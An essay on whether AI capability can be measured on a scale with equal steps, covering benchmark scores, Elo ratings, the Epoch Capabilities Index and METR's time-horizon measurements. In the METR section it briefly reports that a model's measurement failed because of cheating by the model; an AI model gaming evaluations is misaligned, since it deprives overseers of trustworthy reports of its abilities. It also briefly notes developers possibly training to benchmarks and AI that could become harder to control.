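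This shows only that nobody has established that intelligence is a quantity. It could still turn out to be one, as temperature did. Mixing two cups of water at 50 degrees does not make water at 100 degrees, so temperatures do not add up in any obvious way. But physicists could justify treating temperature as a quantity once they had found laws connecting it to pressure, volume and heat. A comparable law for intelligence would have to give us a reason to prefer one scale to another, and the scaling laws do not, since they fit several scales equally well.

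Defining intelligence as something easy to count does not help. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, a definition that gives us numbers but leaves unclear what they measure. According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat artificial general intelligence as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits can be counted, but they also depend on customers and competitors, just as a translator's rates can fall because of machine translation without her becoming less intelligent.

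### Larger than a person

An AI system could be better than people at every important task even if intelligence has no single scale, just as a ship is larger than a person even though size can be measured in many ways. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, "proves" that no machine will ever be larger than a human. It argues that nobody can say whether "human-level largeness" means height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, so any machine must be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. The argument is absurd because many machines are larger than people on every measure anyone cares about.

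*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, even in animals, but that there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and humans. The page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The page accepts that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that AI could run into bottlenecks, but denies that these would conveniently stop AI close to the human level.

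*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, proposes that AI counts as generally intelligent once we can no longer find anything it does worse than people. The post admits that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in a few ways, but argues that this no longer matters, since chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the argument, still thinks that even very capable AI will do some things that look stupid and harm its own aims. Such a system might learn to avoid the tasks it is bad at, as people learn to turn on the light in a dark room. If he is right, AI may never meet AGI Friday's definition, but it could still be dangerous.

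The comparison with chimpanzees is really about power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that we should judge AI's effects by power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of by intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, an AI system's power depends partly on what people let it control, and a company can limit that without making the system less capable. Power is a better guide to what to do about AI than a ranking of minds, although a more capable system may also be harder to control.

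### Better at everything, but by how much?

The replies refute Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything, but they do not show that intelligence multiplies. Suppose that three successive models take tests of mathematics, writing and planning, and that every test has equal steps and a true zero, which is a generous assumption.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
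| Mathematics | 10 | 30 | 74 |
| Writing | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| Planning | 50 | 60 | 64 |
| Average with weights of 80, 10 and 10 per cent | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| Average with weights of 10, 10 and 80 per cent | 46 | 57 | 65 |

Model B beats Model A on every test, so it scores higher whatever weights we choose. Its score is twice Model A's when most of the weight is on mathematics, but only 24 per cent higher when most of it is on planning. Other weights would give any factor between 1.2, its improvement in writing and planning, and 3, its improvement in mathematics.

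Adding Model C also changes the apparent shape of the growth. In the first average, capability compounds, doubling with each model. In the second, the gains shrink from 11 points to 8, so progress looks slower than linear. Two people could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about whether growth was compounding or slowing down.

Model C is better than a person who scores 60 on every test under any weighting, but how many times better depends on the weights. When neither of two models is ahead on every test, even their ranking depends on the weights. A specialist model with 90 in mathematics and 20 in the other two tests would average 76 with the first set of weights, above all three models, and 27 with the second, below all three.

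Size is not a single quantity either. If a sculptor copies a statue with every length doubled, the copy is twice as tall, has four times the surface area and weighs eight times as much. It is clearly larger, but whether it is two, four or eight times larger depends on the measure. The parody therefore supports the claim that machines could become larger than people, but not the claim that they become ten times larger every year.

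Being better at everything also requires a limit on which tasks count. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. We can always invent an environment that gives the better agent a lower score for what it does differently, such as an exam that gives marks for wrong answers. This result matters little for forecasts of superhuman AI, which are about tasks that people care about, such as their jobs. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, has to surpass people in all human intellectual activities, which does not require combining those activities into a single score.

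Researchers can still calculate a growth rate by weighting different abilities for a stated purpose. Statisticians measuring inflation, for example, combine the prices of bread, rent and telephones, which rise at different rates, by weighting each according to how much households spend on it. Researchers could weight the abilities of AI models by how much of an accountant's time goes into using each one. This would give a growth rate for usefulness in accounting, and the rate for nursing would probably be different. The choice of weights would matter less if models' abilities tended to improve together, much as people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But no choice of weights can correct for tests whose points are unequal in size.

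## Whether any capability score has equal steps

Suppose three successive AI models score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on the same test. We can describe their progress in at least three ways.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | Slowing: a gain of 23 points, then 15 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady: a gain of 1 each time |
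| Odds of success | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | Exponential: 2.7 times as high each time |

Anyone who knows one row can calculate the other two, so the test results give no reason to prefer any of them. A longer test would make the percentages more exact but would not change this.

To choose between the rows, we need a reason to think one of them has equal steps. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that we have no such reason for any existing measure of AI. The y-axis is the vertical axis of a graph, and a good one would be an interval scale. Lewis says a claim about growth has to remain true when we move from the score to the thing tested, and again when we move from the thing tested to the capability we care about.

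Rankings usually still hold after both steps. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, even if the test is short and covers only part of the subject. But we can't conclude that she is 50 per cent better unless the score matches the skill tested almost exactly and that skill is almost the same thing as being good at maths.

Sometimes both conditions hold. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch measures speed and speed is what we mean by "fast". A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as well, but speed is only a loose guide to how good a footballer is. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as a typical professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, yet the greatest players can earn many times as much as the rest. Similarly, we can count the words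 a person knows, and the count has a true zero, but learning another 1,000 words improves someone's command of a language much more if they know 2,000 than if they know 30,000.

### Raw benchmark scores

A benchmark's floor and ceiling are not always 0 and 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that guessing scores about 25 per cent on a test with four options per question, and that mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4 solved 92 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 1 per cent of a mock version of the AIME competition. GPT-5 solved 87 per cent of the mock AIME, a gain of 86 points, but could have gained at most 8 points on GSM8K.

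Between the floor and the ceiling, the pattern of scores depends on how many problems the test has at each level of difficulty. Suppose four successive models each advance by one level, and each can solve every problem up to its own level and none above it.

| Number of problems at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Scores of the four models | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 50, 75, 100 | Steady |
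| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 60, 100 | Accelerating |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40, 70, 90, 100 | Slowing |

A designer could try to avoid this by spacing the problems evenly, but that would require a difficulty scale with equal steps, which is the same problem. The designer also has to trade range against precision. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand problems of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but not between models far above or below it. A thousand problems of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but there are few at each level, so the results are noisier.

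Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would weaken the link between score and skill. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies publish their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models did slightly better on the published ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about companies gaming the tests, but it doesn't show whether the points on a test are equal in size.

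### Sudden jumps in ability

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Small models failed almost completely at tasks such as adding long numbers, but models above a certain size could do them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

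If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If only complete answers earn marks, scores barely change as accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 70 per cent, then climb steeply. The same models improve steadily when each correct digit earns a mark. When Schaeffer and his co-authors re-scored arithmetic answers from models in the GPT-3 family, giving credit for nearly correct answers, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements.

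The result shows that a jump in a score is weak evidence of a jump in ability. A smooth curve is no better as evidence that ability rose smoothly, because it also depends on the researcher's choice of marking scheme. For some purposes the harsher scheme is the relevant one. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so a model becomes useful to it quite suddenly. Ho and colleagues cite later work by Schaeffer's group, which found that the choice of metric also affects how well researchers can predict a model's performance.

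### Ratings based on wins and losses

Chess ratings come closer to a true scale. In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. A player rated 100 points above her opponent scores about 64 per cent, whether the ratings are 300 and 200 or 2,900 and 2,800. The zero is arbitrary, so having half of Magnus Carlsen's rating does not mean being half as good at chess.

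The Bradley–Terry model, on which Elo ratings are based, gives each player a strength on a scale with a true zero. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with zero strength always loses, and a player who doubles her strength doubles her odds against every opponent. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points and a doubling adds about 120. If a player's rating rises linearly by 120 points a year, her strength therefore grows exponentially, about doubling each year.

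Researchers can apply the same method to any benchmark by treating each problem as an opponent. A model that solves half of the problems has even odds, and is twice as strong as one that solves a third, which has odds of one to two. By the same calculation, the pupil with 6 out of 10 is 2.25 times as strong as the pupil with 4. These ratios are real, but they compare only the odds of solving the problems in the test. A model that beats another in 99.9 per cent of coding contests is about 1,000 times as strong by this measure, but few people would call it 1,000 times better at programming.

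Winning odds can exaggerate or hide differences in ability because they also depend on how small a difference the contest can detect. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob and both apply for the same jobs. Employers who can detect a difference of 1 per cent will nearly always hire Alice. Employers who can only detect differences of 50 per cent will hire the two about equally often. Alice's rating as a job applicant would be far above Bob's in the first case and close to it in the second, although she is 10 per cent more productive in both.

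This matters less in games, since being good at a game largely means winning it. But the best chess programs never lose to people, so measuring skill by wins would make them infinitely better than any human player. Lewis suggests that they never lose partly because a player has to make a clear mistake to lose a high-level game, and the programs don't make any. Avoiding mistakes is an important part of chess, but perhaps it should not count for almost everything.

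### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most AI models do not play against each other, and many have never taken the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to put them all on one scale, and by June 2026 Epoch AI was calculating it from 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' paper describes the method. A model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The slope, α, says how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is high when the problems in a benchmark are all about equally difficult. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27 per cent is 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart.

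A computer program estimates C, D and α from the scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until its predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

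The method comes from item response theory. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied that theory to AI by treating each task as a test question and each AI system as a person taking the test. Ho and colleagues instead treat a whole benchmark as one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. This lets them use many more benchmarks, but they acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much without adding any new information.

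The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change its predictions. Nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary choices. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 scores 66 per cent higher than GPT-4 on the paper's scale and 19 per cent higher on the public one, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where the zero was set.

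This table shows some of the record scores in data that Epoch AI published in 2026.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed by definition |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed by definition |
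| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI says the record score on the index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If the steps are equal, capability has been growing by a constant amount each year, not compounding. The size of the steps depends on the curve in the index's formula.

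### Why the curve sets the size of the steps

The formula counts the rise from 50 to 73 per cent as equal to the rise from 73 to 88 because it uses a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, which makes the second rise about a third smaller than the first, at 15 points rather than 23. The two versions fitted more than 1,300 real benchmark scores almost equally well. The logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent of the variation and the straight line explained 86.8 per cent. The fit therefore does not show whether the models in the opening example were improving steadily or slowing down.

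Enough data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess ratings originally used a bell curve for players' performances, which implied that weak players would hardly ever beat much stronger ones. Upsets were more common than that, and the logistic curve predicted them better. For AI benchmarks, the equivalent evidence would be scores near 0 and 100 per cent, where the curves differ most, but these scores are too noisy to help much.

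Lewis accepts that changing the curve would leave the overall graph looking much the same. When he replaced each model's ECI score with its rank among all the models, the ranks and scores had a correlation of about 0.97. But rank is a bad measure of the speed of progress. If Anthropic released a model far better than any other on 1 January 2027, the highest rank would go up by one. If the company released 100 slightly improved versions on the way to the same model, the highest rank would go up by 100, although AI would have reached the same level by the same date.

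How fast the ECI rises could similarly depend on how designers build benchmarks. Suppose AI has nearly stopped improving, but designers write new benchmarks that are increasingly sensitive to small differences. Models would still make large gains on each new benchmark. The fitting program can allow for this by giving the newer benchmarks steeper slopes, but only if scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve and the curves differ in nothing but position and steepness. On each benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent would have to represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95 per cent.

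Real benchmarks follow this pattern only roughly. In an older set of data from Epoch AI, models with an ECI near 130 solved about 16 per cent of the mock AIME problems, those near 140 solved about 70 per cent, and GPT-5, near 150, solved about 89 per cent. If the results followed the curve exactly, both ten-point steps would have added the same amount to the log-odds of solving a problem, but the lower step added about 2.5 and the upper about 1.2. This is only an illustration, since just one model was near 150, but the difference shows how much the curve could matter.

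The index holds up well in other respects. When Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random and repeated the calculation 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a similar test with individual questions, whose difficulty the researchers estimated from the answers of 12 models. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the estimates, which had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals. These checks show that the results do not depend on a few benchmarks or models, but they do not test the curve, because every repetition used the same curve.

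### Strict scales and rankings

Psychologists have faced the same difficulty for decades, and those of their methods that assume less also support weaker conclusions. The strictest is the Rasch model, which gives every question the same slope. A one-unit rise in a person's ability then multiplies their odds of success by the same factor on every question, just as a given gain in Elo points multiplies a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent.

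The ECI lacks this property because its slopes vary between benchmarks. One extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, the odds would grow by 73 per cent a year on the first benchmark and triple every year on the second.

Lewis thinks researchers might, with difficulty, be able to assemble AI benchmarks that fit the Rasch model. They would have to discard the problems that don't fit, and could then claim to have a scale with equal steps. But Lewis objects that the steps would measure only the log-odds of solving the remaining problems, and that it would still be unclear how success on those problems relates to being good at mathematics or programming.

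Mokken scaling makes much weaker assumptions. It requires that better models never have a lower chance of solving a problem, but the curve relating ability to that chance can otherwise have any shape and can differ between problems. Researchers can apply it to a far wider range of tests, but they learn only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that keeps the order fits equally well. The ECI is a compromise between the two methods, and Lewis argues that it has the weaknesses of both. The size of its steps depends on an assumption, and its scores still measure success on benchmarks rather than capability itself.

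The psychologist Joel Michell, who complained that his colleagues never established that intelligence is a quantity, also found it suspicious that the equal steps these models produce disappear when measurement becomes perfect. Imagine a perfect test in which each question has an exact threshold, so that everyone above it answers correctly and everyone below it fails. A person who passes the ten easiest questions ranks above one who passes only the easiest nine, but the results don't show how far apart the questions are in difficulty. On a worse test, where people sometimes slip up or get lucky, the results form the smooth curves that psychologists use to calculate those distances.

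One possible answer is that chance is part of ability. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 70 per cent of the time, that figure contains more information than a pass or fail. Lewis accepts this as long as the variation comes from the model's ability and not from errors in the test. This should be easier to check for AI than for people, since researchers can give a model the same problem thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts. But repeated attempts would still give only a probability, and researchers would need a curve to convert it into a distance.

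### Tests for children of different ages

Schools have a problem similar to Epoch AI's. A seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old cannot usefully take the same maths test, so education researchers link the tests for neighbouring age groups through shared questions or pupils. This technique, called vertical scaling, is meant to measure how much children learn from year to year.

According to Lewis, whether children's learning appears to speed up or slow down as they get older depends heavily on the statistical method. Little independent evidence shows which result is right. If researchers cannot settle this question for children with decades of school tests, we should not expect a similar method to settle it for AI.

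There is also much less data for AI. A test for people may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered. The ECI, according to Lewis, covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Difficulty estimates are especially uncertain for benchmarks at the top of the range. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far.

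### Epoch AI's defence

Epoch AI says that a single value of its index means nothing on its own, and that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. But it calls the scale linear. In theory, it says, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend indicates faster progress. Lewis disputes these claims because they require equal steps.

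The best argument for the index is that it makes fairly accurate predictions. Using one number per model, Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. A company that knows a model's ECI can therefore estimate how well the model will do on benchmarks it has not taken. These predictions do not require equal steps, because they would be exactly the same if someone stretched the index and adjusted the curves to match.

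"Impressive" is a psychological word, so we can compare the index with people's impressions. In an analysis that included older models, Ho and colleagues found a gap of about 0.6 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about 1 unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Yet many people found GPT-5 the more disappointing step. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have grown used to the improvements gradually, since OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also warn that the data on older models are sparse. Lewis's simpler explanation is that nothing in the method makes the index's steps match anyone's impressions.

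Neither side can prove much from this case. People's impressions depend on what they expected and are a poor guide to how much a model has improved at tasks they never try. But if impressions don't count as evidence against the index, it is hard to see what "equally impressive" means. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 is supposed to mean, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, calls the work an early attempt.

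Even if the steps are unequal, we can still compare the sizes of some improvements. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the one from o1 to o3 on any scale that keeps the models in the order of their ECI scores, because o1 and o3 both fall between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lewis also accepts that people can roughly compare some gaps that don't overlap. For example, most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similar judgements let us reject absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the 250th power, but they are too rough to tell a steady trend from one that is gradually speeding up.

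### How temperature became measurable

Temperature is the most hopeful precedent. Early thermometers had many of the faults of benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people might want to measure, so each thermometer has a floor and a ceiling. Liquids also expand unevenly as they warm, so two thermometers with different liquids can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, and neither reading is obviously correct.

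Epoch AI's fixed values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. They set the zero and the unit, but they don't guarantee that a model with a score of 140 is halfway between the two models in capability. Lewis cites Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* on how scientists solved this problem for temperature. They used imperfect thermometers to develop theories of heat, used the theories to build better thermometers, and repeated the process until they had a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid.

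A law connecting capability with computation might be AI's equivalent of a theory of heat. Ho and colleagues looked for one within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family differ in size but share the same training method. They expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and measured the slope in each family.

| Family | Rise in capability from ten times the computation | Implied yearly fall in the computation needed for the same capability |
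|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 units | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 units | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 units | 20-fold |

Equal slopes would have been some reason to trust the scale, because a simple law would then hold along its whole length. The lower slope for LLaMA 3.1 could mean that the steps of the index are unequal, or that Meta's newer training method gains less from extra computation. Ho and colleagues don't know the reason, and three families with about four models each are too few to decide between these explanations.

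In some ways AI should be easier to study than people. Researchers can reset a model, test it without tiring it, and remove parts of it, and the scaling laws for prediction error are already unusually regular. But Lewis sees larger obstacles than the makers of thermometers faced. Different liquids expand in nearly the same way when heated, whereas some measures of AI rise in a straight line and others rise exponentially. AI also has no natural fixed points like the freezing of water, and people disagree far more about whether one model is much better than another than about whether one day is much hotter than another.

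Even a scale based on a sound theory may not have equal steps in the sense people care about. A reader of Lewis's essay commented that cooling something by one degree is easy at 285 kelvins and extremely hard near absolute zero. A physicist measuring the energy in a gas and an engineer building a refrigerator could therefore want different scales. If AI researchers found a law of capability, it would simplify some calculations, but we would still have to ask how capability on that scale relates to jobs, discoveries or danger.

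### Using prices and output instead

Lewis prefers to rely more on economic measures, which he considers the least bad. Money has a true zero and equal units. If a company pays £200 a month for a new model and would pay only £100 for the old one, the new model is worth twice as much to it, even if nobody can say how much more capable it is. Economic measures also concern things that matter in themselves. It is easier to see why a doubling of unemployment would be serious than to know whether to worry about an ECI of 300.

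Economic results depend on much more than the models, which is also the drawback of OpenAI and Microsoft's profit test for artificial general intelligence. Companies also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, so the effects may appear long after the capability does. A rise in AI revenue therefore shows that people are spending more on AI, but not how much of the increase comes from better models.

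A trend can be unreliable even when the quantity has a true zero, as revenue does. Another reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the rest of the world economy in about three years. That forecast is hard to believe, even though revenue is compounding in the strict sense.

Lewis therefore recommends replacing questions about general capability with more specific ones wherever possible. Someone who wants to know whether AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous can look at the number of incidents, the price of insurance against them, the software flaws researchers report and the results of security tests. Each of these measures has weaknesses, and people may disagree about how to weigh them. But if an insurance premium doubles, it has doubled whatever scale is used, and an insurer can investigate how much of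 the increase is due to AI.

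## Whether longer tasks mean exponential progress

METR describes AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in working time, which, like money, has a true zero and equal units. That length has doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019, and METR's chart of it has become one of the best-known arguments that AI is improving exponentially.

### How METR measures a time horizon

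METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

No single set of tasks was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so METR combined three sets. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, one set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, at the other end, has machine-learning problems that keep most experts busy for eight hours. HCAST supplies most of the tasks in between.

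METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the result is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

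METR then gives each model several attempts at every task (six in its current procedure) and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. METR also reports the 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which the chance is 80 per cent.

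On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

### The series and its limits

This table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models as they stood in the spring of 2026.

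| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time depend on the period. The original paper gave seven months for the whole series since 2019 and said that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) then revised the task set and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although in March it corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent estimates. Extrapolated over one year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold at seven months per doubling,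 eightfold at four months and 17-fold at 89 days.

The latest estimates are the least certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR with too few harder ones to set a firm upper limit. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June 2026, it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem Metavert links to cheating by the model.

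METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

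Some limits will remain even with better tasks. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and that someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude.

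Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers these problems fatal. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, mostly from its own circle, on unrealistic tasks. METR acknowledges that a computer can score every task, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require using a scarce resource well.

These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of real work, but weaker reasons to reject the trend. If real tasks were always ten times harder than METR's, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same. At four months per doubling, models would reach any given level about 13 months later. The criticism weakens the case for the trend only if the gap between test tasks and real work is growing.

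### What a doubling means

Toby Ord has discussed a simple model that would explain why horizons double. Suppose a model has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time, and that one failure ruins the task. Call the failure rate λ. If we divide a task of length t into n short pieces, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

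success = exp(−λt)

The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the chance of success, exp(−λt), equals one half. This length is (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, so halving the failure rate λ doubles the horizon, just as a substance that decays half as fast has twice the half-life.

Measuring progress by task length can make small improvements in accuracy look dramatic. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 per cent, that length doubles to 138 steps, and at 99.75 per cent it roughly quadruples to 277.

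In this model, exponential growth in the horizon means that the failure rate falls by the same proportion in every period. One possible reason is that longer tasks contain more distinct steps, and an AI system fails at the kinds of step that were rare in its training data. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of relevant training data, for example, the horizon would double whenever the data quadrupled. The horizon would grow exponentially as long as the data did, and its growth would slow when good examples became scarce.

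We can also test the model. Success is 80% when λt equals ln 1.25, or about 0.22, and 50% when λt equals ln 2, or about 0.69, so the 50% horizon should always be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

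METR's curve and the constant-failure-rate model therefore give different success rates for both short and long tasks, even if we make them match at 4 hours 49 minutes.

| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

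Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than the simple model predicts. METR's curve gives it a much higher chance of completing very long tasks than the simple model does, but METR had few tasks of that length to test this.

The model did better with older systems. METR originally put GPT-3.5's 50% horizon at 36 seconds and its 80% horizon at 10 seconds, a ratio of 3.6. Its first figures for Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 63 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. From GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 1,450-fold and the 80% horizon about 380-fold. Occasional failures on fairly short tasks have therefore fallen more slowly than the headline trend suggests.

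Differences between tasks could account for much of this. GPT-5's results show that a model may be reliable at one two-hour task and hopeless at another. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some model and the other half have one of 30 hours. Success on each half follows the simple formula exactly, but across all the tasks it falls to 80 per cent at 22 minutes and to 50 per cent at 2 hours 11 minutes, a ratio of about six. Halving every failure rate would still double both the 80 and 50 per cent horizons, even though no single failure rate describes the model.

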